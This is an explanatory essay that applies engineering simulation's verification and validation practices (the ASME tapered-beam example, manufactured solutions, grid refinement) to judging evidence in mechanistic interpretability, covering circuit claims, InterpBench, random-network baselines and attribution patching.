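# What verification and validation in engineering simulation can teach interpretability research about evidence

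## What engineers mean by verification and validation, and what a circuit claim is

Verification and validation (V&V) is the engineering practice of testing whether a computer simulation can be trusted. Engineers simulate wings, reactors and car crashes because full-scale tests are expensive and some, such as making a nuclear containment building fail, cannot be done. The American Nuclear Society published a guide to the practice in 1987, followed by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 1998 and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 2006. The guides divide the question of whether to believe a simulation into narrower questions about its software, arithmetic, physics and intended use.

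Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to work out which internal parts of a trained neural network, such as the one behind an AI chatbot, produce a given behaviour. Like engineering simulations, their explanations can be wrong for several unrelated reasons: the software that found the explanation may have a bug, the researchers may have sampled too few inputs, the idea itself may be mistaken, or someone may have applied a sound idea to cases that nobody tested. Engineers have a separate check for each of these faults, so we can compare the two fields to ask which checks a given interpretability finding has passed.

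### One beam, from object to measurement

The ASME committee that wrote the 2006 guide also devised a teaching example. The eventual interest is how far the tip of an aircraft wing moves under load, but the committee replaced the wing with a simpler structure, a tapered beam that sticks out from a wall and carries a spread-out load. Schwer (2009) walked through the example step by step in *What is V&V*, and ASME published it as *An Illustration of the Concepts of Verification and Validation* (2012). Engineers still use the problem. *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* (Eça, Dowding and colleagues, 2022) applies the validation procedures of two standards to it.

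Getting from the beam to a number takes several translations. The conceptual model is a list of assumptions: the material is uniform and elastic, the beam bends only a little and in one plane, and the wall lets the beam's end rotate slightly, as if a spring held it. The mathematical model turns the list into an equation:

d²/dx² [ E · I(x) · d²w/dx² ] = q(x)

Here w(x) is the deflection at distance x from the wall, q(x) is the load per unit length, and E is the stiffness of the material. I(x) measures how strongly the cross-section resists bending, and it shrinks towards the tip. The computational model divides the beam into short elements and solves an approximate version of the equation on them. It gives a tip deflection in millimetres, which an engineer can compare with how far the tip of a real beam moves.

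*Code verification* checks that software correctly implements its intended method, using problems with known answers. Schwer's example used a simpler beam, with a uniform load and no spring at the wall, because a formula gives its exact deflection. In theory, the error is proportional to the square of the element length, so halving the length should cut the error to a quarter. The program's errors did fall at that rate. Checking the rate is a stricter test than checking only that the answer is close, since a bug can leave an answer nearly right but change how it converges. Even so, according to the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), no number of successful tests can prove a complex code free of errors. Where no formula exists, engineers can choose an answer and construct a problem to fit it. Building networks with known circuits follows the same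 idea.

*Solution verification*, which ASME calls calculation verification, estimates the numerical error in a particular result when the exact answer is unknown. With the wall spring left out, the tapered beam's computed deflection was 13.099 mm on 4 elements, 13.008 mm on 8 and 12.992 mm on 12. If the error is C·h², where h is the element length (0.5, 0.25 and 0.167 m), the gap between the 4-element and 8-element answers gives C ≈ 0.482, and the gap between the 8-element and 12-element answers gives C ≈ 0.481. The two values agree, so the squared law holds for this beam as well. Extending it to h = 0 gives 12.978 mm, as does a run on 200 elements. The 12-element answer is therefore about 0.10 percent too high. Schwer reports 0.128 percent, using a standard index that adds a safety margin. His rule of thumb is that this error should be ten to a hundred times smaller than the accuracy required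 for validation.

*Validation* measures how well the model agrees with the real thing for a stated use. With the wall spring restored, the predicted tip deflection was 14.24 mm. Ten tests averaged 15.36 mm, a difference of 7.29 percent, which is within the 10 percent limit the plan had set beforehand. (Schwer does not say whether the tests were real or the committee invented the data for teaching.) Predicted and measured strain on the beam's surface differed by 4.57 percent. Tip deflection is the quantity that matters for the wing, but agreement on a second quantity gives some assurance that the model is right for the right reason.

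*Uncertainty quantification* means stating how far a result could be wrong, and from which sources. Supports vary in springiness and beams vary in stiffness, so the example uses 20 measurements of the support and 10 of the material and runs the model over the resulting spread. This gives a range of predictions to compare with the range of test results. A single test can make a model look more accurate than it is. An engineer who stopped after one test, which gave 14.44 mm, would have reported an error of 1.39 percent, a result Schwer calls lucky. The error from ten tests was about five times as large.

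### Why the checks come in that order

Schwer (2006), in *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation*, lists as a key principle that verification must precede validation. The main reason is that errors can cancel. For example, if a bug made the simulated beam 7 percent too flexible, the prediction would rise from 14.24 to 15.24 mm, within 1 percent of the test average. Anyone who went straight to the comparison would conclude that the model was accurate, even though a programming error had hidden a fault in its physics. Code verification similarly comes before solution verification because, while a bug remains, nobody can tell how much of the error comes from coarse elements.

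Verification can't correct a wrong equation. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) explains that validation is about how a simulation relates to the real world, while verification leaves that relationship out. If the engineers in the beam example had assumed a perfectly rigid wall, their answer would have been 12.98 mm, with a numerical error of only about 0.1 percent, but it would have been more than 15 percent below the test results.

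Uncertainty quantification enters the sequence at more than one point. The National Research Council treats validation as dependent on it, because engineers can conclude little from a mismatch with experiment until they know the numerical error and how much uncertain inputs spread the results. They need it again when they predict a case they have not measured.

Validation also requires data that were not used to adjust the model. Adjusting a model's unknown values until it fits a set of measurements is calibration, and in Schwer's terms a model that fits those same measurements is calibrated rather than validated. One such unknown value is the springiness of the wall. In *V&V Example Problem*, an earlier variant of the beam exercise, Paez, Simons and colleagues (2007) estimated it from 20 untapered beams on the same kind of support and kept ten tapered beams for validation.

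The same exercise shows that whether a model is accurate enough depends on the acceptance rule. Paez and colleagues wrote three. One required predictions within 10 percent of the average measured deflection at four points along the beam, and another required predictions within three standard deviations of that average. The model passed both. The third compared the whole scatter of predictions with the scatter of test results, and the model, now with a randomly varying spring, failed at all four points. The bending equation was the same throughout. The rule should be based on the decision the model will be used for. Adequacy also depends on the quantity being predicted. The National Research Council points out that a model may estimate the average stress in a part well and the maximum stress badly, so no single statement of accuracy covers both.

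### What a circuit claim is

A language network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and its layers add to that list one after another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the list after layer ℓ roughly as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

with a rescaling step left out. Attention heads mostly move information from one position in the text to another. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at each position. Heads, MLP layers and the single neurons inside them are *components*, and the numbers that a component produces on a given input are its *activations*, or activity. Since each layer adds its output to a running total, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and see how the answer changes.

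Barez and colleagues give a small example of an interpretability claim. Suppose a neuron's activity is high whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and that raising or lowering this activity by hand pushes the network's output towards or away from blue things. A researcher may then conclude that the neuron stands for blue. Barez and colleagues expect such a claim to include both the correlation and the intervention.

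A *circuit* claim also covers how components connect. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out some behaviour. Suppose a network is given the text "The cup is blue. The colour of the cup is" and continues with "blue". A researcher might claim that three of the network's hundreds or thousands of components produce this answer: the blue neuron responds at the word "blue", an attention head in a middle layer carries that signal to the end of the text, and a late MLP layer turns it into a higher score for the word "blue".

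Researchers test such claims by changing the activity inside the network. *Ablation* means replacing a component's activity with zero, with its average, or with activity from another input. If the claim is right, ablating the attention head should remove most of the preference for "blue". *Patching* means copying activity from one run into another. A researcher could run the network on "The cup is red", save the head's activity at the end of the text, and paste it into the "blue" run. The network should then answer "red".

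Both tests show that the head matters, but not that the three components suffice. To test sufficiency, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's output, a property they call *faithfulness*. If the full network scores "blue" 4 points above "red" and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, then by one common measure the circuit recovers 75 percent of the behaviour.

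For circuits meant to explain a general capability, Barez and colleagues describe the usual standard of success in similar terms. Researchers define the capability by a dataset of questions, and the circuit succeeds if it recovers the network's performance on that dataset. Other studies trace a circuit for only one input. Their survey also warns that an analysis may find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

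Single neurons are often poor units for this work. Many respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, perhaps because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, although Barez and colleagues treat that account as a hypothesis. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that researchers train to get round the problem. It rewrites a component's activity as a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

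in which each φ is a "feature", a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary, and each α says how strongly that feature is present. Only a few of the α's are above zero for any one input, which is what "sparse" refers to. A researcher can then build a circuit out of features instead of neurons. The sum is approximate, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may have no causal role in the network, or may be illusory.

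### The correspondence

A circuit claim, like the beam equation, represents something more complicated and lets people predict what that thing will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. If the explanation generates the predictions, then it corresponds to the simulation model, and the network corresponds to the beam.

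The table sets out the pairing. The claims in quotation marks are typical in form, but their numbers are invented.

| Engineering term | The beam | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Physical system | The beam in the laboratory | The trained network |
| Simulation model | The bending equation, with a spring at the wall | The explanation, such as the three-part "blue" circuit |
| Code | The program that solves the equation on short elements | The software that finds circuits and scores them |
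| Code verification | On a plainer beam, errors fall at the rate that theory predicts | "Given a network whose circuit we built ourselves, the software finds that circuit." |
| Solution verification | Numerical error of about 0.13 percent on 12 elements | "Doubling the number of test prompts moves the faithfulness score by less than one percentage point." |
| Validation | Prediction 7.29 percent from the average of ten tests | "On new prompts, the circuit correctly predicts which ablations will change the answer in 90 cases out of 100." |
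| Uncertainty quantification | Scatter in the support and the material, carried through to the deflection | "Faithfulness is 75 percent, and between 60 and 85 percent depending on the prompts and the kind of ablation." |
| Good enough for this decision | Inside the 10 percent limit set in advance | "The circuit is accurate enough to tell us which component to monitor, but too incomplete to show that the failure cannot happen." |

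Some rows match more closely than others. Validation is the easiest to match because in both fields it means comparing a prediction with the real system. Solution verification is the hardest because a circuit has no mesh elements whose size can be halved. The closest counterparts are the approximations researchers accept when they use a limited set of prompts, a dictionary of limited size, or a quick estimate of a component's effect where an exact one would take too long.

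If researchers pick the components that give the highest faithfulness score on some prompts and then report the score on those same prompts, an engineer would call the result calibration. Measuring the score on fresh prompts is a validation test.

Explanations also have levels, as the beam model does. "The network copies the colour word" is a conceptual model, and "this head in this layer does the copying" is closer to a computational one. When a prediction fails, the idea itself may be wrong, or only the choice of head.

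Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network in three steps: decomposing it, describing what the parts do, and "validation of descriptions". The last step and their definition of understanding both support treating the explanation as the thing under test. No published work appears to apply the whole engineering scheme to circuit findings, so this report assigns code verification, solution verification, uncertainty quantification and decision adequacy to particular kinds of interpretability claim itself. This mapping should be judged by whether it helps, and it does not fit in some places.

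### Networks as models of the world

Engineers have already applied V&V to neural networks, but with the network in a different role. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) covers networks that researchers train to predict a physical system, often as a faster substitute for a simulation. Its running example is a network that takes the thickness of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland and the friction beneath it, and predicts how fast the ice moves. Here the glacier is the physical system and the network is the model.

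Each activity then involves different work. For code verification, Jakeman and colleagues suggest generating data from a random network, training a second network on those data, and checking whether it recovers the first. For solution verification, they want to measure how the error on realistic benchmark problems changes with the training sample and the random starting point of training. Validation compares the glacier model with observations of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, and the application is predicting the glacier's mass in 2100. Uncertainty quantification also accounts for limited training data and imperfect optimisation of the network, both of which matter far less for a beam.

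The beam engineers' best check, that the error falls to a quarter when they halve the element size, has no ready equivalent for neural networks. Neural networks generally have no known rate of convergence to test against, and their error often levels off early because training settles on a solution that is only locally optimal.

This arrangement has institutional support from ASME. Clementi and Barba mention its subcommittee for machine-learning models in *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020), and the subcommittee's standard was still in development in 2023, according to Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models*. Explanation has a modest role in the arrangement. The last of Jakeman and colleagues' 16 recommendations is to explain how the network reaches its predictions, as further evidence to help people trust it.

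The pairing in the table suits interpretability better because the explanation is what is in doubt in a circuit claim. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't model a single real system, such as a glacier, that anyone could check it against, and interpretability researchers ask what the network computes, whether or not its output is true. The two kinds of validation can also give different results. If the glacier network predicts badly, but researchers correctly work out that it ignores friction and uses only ice thickness, then the network fails validation as a model of the glacier and their explanation of the network passes.

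## Networks built with known circuits as tests of discovery tools

Schwer could check the beam program against a formula because he had simplified the beam until a formula existed. Simplifying can also remove the part an engineer wants to test. One standard exact solution in fluid dynamics describes a fluid between two flat plates, one of them sliding. The fluid's speed changes linearly across the gap, so the term for friction inside the fluid is zero, as Roy (2005) notes in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*. A program could calculate that term wrongly and still give the right answer.

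This problem is harder in interpretability research because nobody knows for certain which circuits a trained language model contains. A discovery tool could therefore return a wrong circuit without anyone noticing.

### Starting from the answer

Where no suitable formula exists, engineers use the *method of manufactured solutions*. Roache and Steinberg set it out in the 1980s, and Roache (2019) explains it in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*. The engineer picks a solution and works backwards to a problem that has it, rather than starting with an equation and looking for its solution.

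Take a beam of length 1 and stiffness 1 whose cross-section term is I(x) = 1 − x/2, and decide that its deflection will be w(x) = x⁴. The left-hand side of the beam equation then becomes

d²/dx² [ (1 − x/2) · 12x² ] = d²/dx² [ 12x² − 6x³ ] = 24 − 36x

The right-hand side of that equation is the load, so x⁴ is the exact deflection of this beam under the load 24 − 36x, as long as the conditions at its two ends also come from x⁴. The load pushes down on the inner two-thirds of the beam and up on the outer third. No wing would carry such a load, but the program can solve for it like any other.

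Many equations have no load to adjust, so the engineer adds an extra term, known as a source term. Roache's first example is the Burgers equation, a simplified description of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − α · ∂²u/∂x² = 0

He chooses u = A + sin(B), with B = x − Ct, which is a wave moving at speed C. The wave does not solve the equation, because the left-hand side comes to

Q = −C · cos(B) + [A + sin(B)] · cos(B) + α · sin(B)

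instead of zero. If Roache puts Q on the right-hand side, the wave becomes the exact solution of the modified equation. All the original terms are still there, so the program has to calculate each of them correctly to reproduce the wave.

Choosing a low power such as x⁴ as the function keeps the arithmetic short, but Roy recommends sines and exponentials because repeated differentiation never reduces them to zero, which would drop a term from the test. He also advises keeping the terms similar in size, so that a large one does not hide a mistake in a small one.

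The engineer then solves the modified problem on at least two meshes and compares each result with the chosen answer. If the error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where h is the element size, then p is the *order of accuracy*, and two errors are enough to calculate it:

p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln(r)

The observed order of accuracy is p = ln(E₂/E₁)/ln(r), where E₁ is the error on the finer mesh, E₂ is the error on the coarser one, and r is the ratio of the coarse element size to the fine one. If the error is 0.040 on the coarse mesh and 0.010 on the fine one, and the coarse elements are twice as long, then p = ln(4)/ln(2) = 2. The program passes if its theoretical order is also 2. A faulty program might have errors of 0.012 and 0.006 on the same meshes. Both are smaller than the correct program's errors, but p is only 1, so something in the code does not match the theory.

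This makes the test very sensitive. According to Roache, a cruder formula at a single point on the boundary can reduce the order of the whole solution from 2 to 1, even when it hardly changes the size of the error. He adds that engineers new to the method often doubt it can find subtle mistakes, and those who still dislike it later usually complain that it finds too many.

### What manufactured solutions can catch

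Following Knupp and Salari, Roy ranks four ways of checking a simulation code, from weakest to strictest. In the first, an expert judges whether the output seems right. The second tests whether the error against a known answer is small enough. The third tests whether the error shrinks as the mesh elements get smaller, and the fourth tests whether it shrinks at the rate theory predicts. Roy recommends the fourth as the standard for accepting a code because it is the hardest to pass by luck.

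Roy illustrates it with two fluid-flow programs, Premo and Wind, and the equations for a gas that flows without friction. He built the chosen answer from sines and cosines, with the gas moving faster than sound, and ran both programs on five meshes, halving the spacing each time to go from 9 × 9 points to 129 × 129. Both programs use methods of order 2. Premo's observed order settled at 2, while Wind's seemed to settle slightly above it, and Roy says a finer mesh would probably give a clearer result. He counts both programs as verified, but only for the options he ran. His meshes were regular grids, and he says a more general test would stretch and skew them.

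*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) describes a test of the method. Knupp planted mistakes in a fluid-flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari looked for them without knowing what Knupp had done. Roache reports that there were 21 cases, including one placebo in which Knupp changed nothing. Salari caught all ten mistakes that would have made the program's answers inaccurate, and several less serious ones.

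Several other mistakes got through, as the two had expected, because they did not affect how the error shrinks. For example, a mistake in the part of the program that solves the equations step by step may make it slower to reach the same answer. Roache does not count such mistakes as verification failures, since they don't affect accuracy. The method also cannot test choices unrelated to element size, such as how far the simulated air should extend from a wing.

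### Networks with a planted circuit

For interpretability, the equivalent of a manufactured solution is a network built to contain a chosen circuit. The most direct way to build one is to set its weights without training. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) does this for transformers, the type of network used in most language systems. The user writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do, and Tracr translates each operation into a component of the network.

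One such program, frac_prevs, computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a x x" it gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Tracr gives each of the program's variables a place in the list of numbers that the layers add to. An MLP layer writes a 1 in one place if the current token is x and a 0 otherwise. An attention head in the next layer averages these values over all positions so far and writes the result in another place. The circuit consists of that MLP layer and that head, and anyone who has the program knows the circuit.

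Networks made this way look very little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero and that no two concepts share the same numbers. They therefore built InterpBench, a collection of 86 new networks trained to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr, and the last is a simplified version of one that other researchers had traced by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

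At the start of training, each MLP layer in the Tracr circuit is matched to the MLP layer at the same depth in the new network, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head at the same depth. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, more than the circuits need, so some heads are left unmatched.

Three penalties then shape the weights. The first is for wrong answers on ordinary inputs. The second makes the assigned components do their assigned jobs, using the same kind of patching that researchers use to test circuits. Suppose the input is "x a x x" and the trainer patches in the assigned MLP layer's activity from a run on "a a x a". The same swap in the original program changes the last answer from 3/4 to 1/4, so the penalty grows with the difference between 1/4 and the network's last answer. The third penalty, which Gupta and colleagues added, applies when patching a component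 outside the circuit changes the answer.

Without that addition, components outside the circuit affected the output, even though the assigned components behaved correctly. With it, the 16 main networks agreed with their circuits on every validation input under both kinds of patching. In a more detailed check, patching any single component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9 percent of the time, and patching most of them never changed it.

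The planted circuits are still less certain than manufactured solutions, which are exact by algebra. Replacing components outside the circuit with their average activity had almost no effect, but replacing them with zero sometimes changed the output. In one network, zeroing the median outside component changed the output 75 percent of the time. The added penalty allows this because patching a component that contributes the same amount on every input never changes the answer during training, while setting it to zero removes that contribution. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Whether a constant contribution belongs to a circuit is partly a matter of definition, which has to be settled before a benchmark can be used to judge whether a tool is right.

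### How well the tools recover planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards through the network, ablating one connection at a time and removing it for good if the output barely changes. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network it can switch off while keeping the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues ran one version that switches off components and another that switches off connections. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A refined version, with integrated gradients, averages the gradients at several points between two inputs.

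Each method returns a larger or smaller circuit depending on a setting, so its score is the area under a curve that plots true connections found against false ones included, over the whole range of settings. A score of 1 means the method separates true connections from false ones perfectly, and guessing would give 0.5.

ACDC scored significantly better than every other method except edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Its lead over component-level subnetwork probing had a p-value of about 0.0004 and an effect size of 0.742, meaning that a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen score from the other method about 74 percent of the time. Across all the methods compared with ACDC, the effect size ranged from 0.54, which is close to a tie, to 0.91. On one network, however, every other method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC.

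An earlier comparison of ACDC and subnetwork probing had found no clear difference. It relied mostly on circuits that researchers had traced by hand, and those circuits are uncertain. In the hand-traced circuit from GPT-2 small, some components outside the circuit affect the output more than some inside it. If the reference circuit contains mistakes, a more accurate tool may score worse for disagreeing with it. Tests on networks with planted circuits showed a clear difference between the two methods, which is the best evidence so far that such networks are useful.

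Gupta and colleagues call the refined attribution method as good as ACDC on these tasks because they found no significant difference between the two, but 16 networks may be too few to detect a modest difference. More importantly, the area under the curve summarizes performance over every possible setting. A researcher studying an ordinary network has to pick one setting without knowing the true circuit, and a high area does not guarantee that the circuit found at that setting will be complete.

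### Networks with nothing to find

A tool that finds planted circuits might also find circuits where there are none. Salari and Knupp used a placebo to guard against a similar error, by checking that Salari would not report a mistake in an untouched program. The equivalent in interpretability is to run a tool on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans in a standard way. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that many interpretability methods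 would fail the same kind of test, sometimes for more complicated reasons.

They propose comparing a trained network with many random copies of the same design. The researcher applies the same method to all of them and counts how many random copies, k, score at least as well as the trained network. With B copies in total,

p-value = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies does as well, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies it would be 1/21, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

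They tried this on *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to read some property from a network's activity. In the first task, probes used the activity of BERT, an older language network, to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. Many researchers would take the first result alone as evidence that BERT represents sentiment.

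The probes did detect information about sentiment. A review that contains the word "terrible" is probably negative, and random layers scramble the word without destroying it. It would therefore be a mistake to credit BERT with working out the sentiment. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies, and their margin over the copies was much smaller than their margin over guessing.

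Their last probing task gave a clearer positive result. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it read the places' names. The word embeddings already explained about 45 percent of the variation in location before any layer had acted on them. With random layers, this fell to about 38 percent by the end of the network. The trained layers preserved more of it, and by the final layers they scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. So training added geographical structure, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

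Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often judge them by how easy their features are to describe. To do this at scale, they have one language model describe each feature from examples, then test how well a model can use the description to predict when the feature will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on random networks and found that the scores were too similar to those from trained networks to distinguish the two. A random network still receives real words, and a feature may be easy to describe just because it responds to one of them. A high score is therefore not evidence that a feature reflects anything the network learned, though the features of trained networks may still be meaningful.

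Methods that intervene on the network can also produce explanations for random networks. Méloux and colleagues cite other studies in which this happened with circuit searches and with tests of whether a network follows a given algorithm.

These comparisons take little work. Besides reinitialising all the weights, a researcher can randomise a single layer to see whether a finding depends on it, or use a half-trained copy to see when the finding appeared. But Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that beating random networks is a low bar. A circuit may pass because it reflects something the network learned, and still be one of several that explain the behaviour equally well.

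### Where current practice falls on Roy's ranking

Much interpretability evidence is still at the lowest of Roy's four levels, expert judgement. A researcher looks at a circuit or a list of features and finds it convincing. Automated descriptions of features are also at this level, with a language model as the expert. The results on random networks show that such judgement can be very weak evidence.

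Recovery scores on planted circuits reach the second level because they measure error against a known answer. But nobody has worked out what score a tool needs before a researcher can rely on it in a network whose circuit is unknown, so it is unclear whether an area of 0.9 is good enough.

The third level would require a tool's errors to shrink as researchers give it more prompts or computing time. Researchers could test this on InterpBench today by repeating the comparison with larger samples and plotting the scores. If a tool's score stops improving well short of 1, the remaining error comes from the method rather than from too few prompts or too little computing time.

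At the fourth level the comparison mostly fails, because no theory predicts how quickly a circuit search should approach the true circuit. Some parts of a tool have known rates. Errors from random sampling should fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. The average in integrated gradients approximates an integral, so for a smooth function its error should also fall at a predictable rate as the tool uses more points. Checking these rates would expose some bugs, but it would not show that the integral identifies the right connections.

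Engineers, too, often stop at the second level. The makers of ANSYS and ABAQUS, two commercial programs for structural analysis, have documented roughly 270 verification cases. In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2007) praise the documentation but object that nearly all the cases aim at "engineering accuracy" and do not measure the numerical error precisely. They also mention a study in which three commercial fluid-flow programs did badly on fairly simple verification problems. Roache cites a 2015 assessment that users in general still should not assume that someone has verified a program they buy or download. Unlike interpretability researchers, however, engineers can run stricter tests if they want to, and those tests have existed for decades.

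Nobody seems to have repeated Salari and Knupp's experiment for interpretability. Researchers could plant bugs in a circuit-finding program, such as a connection it never ablates or two heads with swapped labels, and see whether its InterpBench scores reveal them. Recovery scores alone cannot show which kinds of bug a benchmark can catch, because they reflect both bugs in the program and flaws in the method it implements.

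### Whether planted circuits have to be realistic

One objection to all these tests is that planted circuits differ from the ones networks learn. People made the same complaint about manufactured solutions. Roache replies that code verification is pure mathematics, so it doesn't matter whether the chosen solution could occur in nature. A program that solves the beam equation performs the same operations for a strange load as for a sensible one. A realistic solution can even be a worse test, because some terms of the equations may be so small that a mistake in them would hardly show, as happens in the thin layer of air next to a wing.

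The reply works for circuit-finding tools if the question is whether the software works as documented. A program that mistakenly swaps the labels of two heads will also do so in a Tracr network, however odd the weights are. Tracr's simplicity helps here because the circuit is certain and a person can check every weight.

Success on planted circuits does not show that a method finds real ones. The beam program rests on a theory that covers all smooth solutions, so success on one of them is evidence about the rest. No such theory connects planted circuits with learned ones. ACDC, for instance, relies on the assumption that ablating an important connection will change the output. This is often false in trained networks, because a second pathway can take over when the first one fails. If two connections do the same job, ACDC can remove the first without any visible effect and return a circuit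 that contains only the second. InterpBench can't reveal this weakness, because its training penalises backups. Patching an assigned component has to change the answer exactly as the program predicts, which could not happen if another component compensated.

Unrealistic networks can also make a good tool look bad. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, perhaps because the networks were trained until they matched the circuits perfectly. Subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching depend on gradients, so their low scores may partly reflect how the networks were made. This weakens the paper's claim that tools that fail on InterpBench will also fail on large language models. But the refined attribution method also relies on gradients and did well, so small gradients can't fully explain the low scores.

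Roache makes exceptions that apply here. He says realistic solutions are useful for tuning the adjustable settings of an error estimate or studying how turbulence models perform. Both tasks depend on what real problems are like, and neither checks whether the code matches its equations. Choosing how readily ACDC should discard a connection is the same kind of tuning. Gupta and colleagues give such tuning as a reason for going beyond Tracr, whose networks they consider too unlike trained ones to tune a method on.

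The networks built by Gupta and colleagues resemble ordinary trained networks in some respects. Their weights have a similar spread, and when ACDC prunes them, their accuracy falls in a pattern closer to that of trained networks than Tracr's does. However, each network is tiny and carries out a single algorithm, while a language model does thousands of things with the same components. Because networks with so few concepts don't have to pack several into the same neurons, Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders. They suggest training each network to follow many circuits at once. That would make the test harder in the way that matters most for large networks, but the circuits could also interfere with one another more, which would make it harder to show that each network uses the circuits it was trained to follow.

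## Sparse dictionaries, attribution graphs and the test of refinement

Researchers know the correct explanation of a circuit they planted, but not of an ordinary network. Engineers simulating a wing also lack an exact answer to compare against, so they usually estimate the numerical error in a result by repeating the calculation on finer grids and seeing what value the results approach. Interpretability researchers can do much the same when they use a quick estimate in place of an exact measurement. It is harder to do this when refining the list of concepts in the explanation.

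### Estimating an error without knowing the answer

Suppose a program gives 0.9600 on a coarse grid, 0.9900 after the engineer halves the spacing, and 0.9975 after another halving. The answer moved by 0.0300 the first time and by 0.0075 the second, a quarter as much. With a refinement ratio r of 2, the observed order of accuracy is

p = ln(0.0300 / 0.0075) / ln(2) = 2

A third grid has taken the place of the known answer. *Richardson extrapolation* then follows the trend down to zero spacing. If f₁ is the finest result and f₂ the next finest,

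f ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1) = 0.9975 + 0.0075 / 3 = 1.0000

The finest result is therefore about 0.0025 too low. Since that is only an estimate, engineers usually report a *grid convergence index*, which multiplies it by a safety factor and expresses it as a share of the finest result:

GCI = 1.25 × 0.0075 / (3 × 0.9975) ≈ 0.31%

Schwer's figure of 0.128 percent for the beam is the same kind of index.

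Roy's *Verification*, an entry in a mathematical encyclopedia, gives the conditions for using this method. The grids must be fine enough for the largest error term to dominate the others, which Roy calls extremely difficult to achieve in complex applications. Errors from rounding and from stopping the solver early must also be much smaller than the grid error. Roy advises centring the uncertainty band on the computed value, here 0.9975, because an extrapolated value can be wrong or even physically impossible.

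### Attribution patching as a numerical approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every component. A large network may have billions of them. *Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with a calculation based on gradients. According to Kramár and colleagues in *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component on a pair of prompts. The estimate is

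effect ≈ gradient × δ

where δ is the change in the component's activity and the gradient is the slope of the output score at the starting point. It would be exact if the score changed along a straight line.

One attention head carries the colour word in the "blue" circuit. Suppose moving its activity a fraction x of the way from its value in the "red" run to its value in the "blue" run raises the preference for "blue" by 1 − (1 − x)³ points. The full patch then raises it by 1 point. Attribution patching uses the slope at the start, which is 3, so it estimates a rise of 3 points. The estimate is three times too large because the effect levels off as x increases.

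The version with *integrated gradients* averages the slope over several points along the path, and the number of points works like the number of elements in the beam. For the invented curve above, the estimates are:

| Steps | Slopes taken at midpoints | Error | Slopes taken at endpoints | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.3750 | 0.6250 |
| 4 | 0.9844 | 0.0156 | 0.6563 | 0.3438 |
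| 8 | 0.9961 | 0.0039 | 0.8203 | 0.1797 |

With midpoints, doubling the steps cuts the error to a quarter, as in the beam program, and Richardson extrapolation from those three estimates gives 1.000. With endpoints, each doubling only roughly halves the error. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a case study of how researchers push a network towards refusing requests, notes in its appendix that the original code for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients used endpoints. The study switched to midpoints, which required no extra computation. A researcher who didn't know which rule a program used could find out by doubling the steps.

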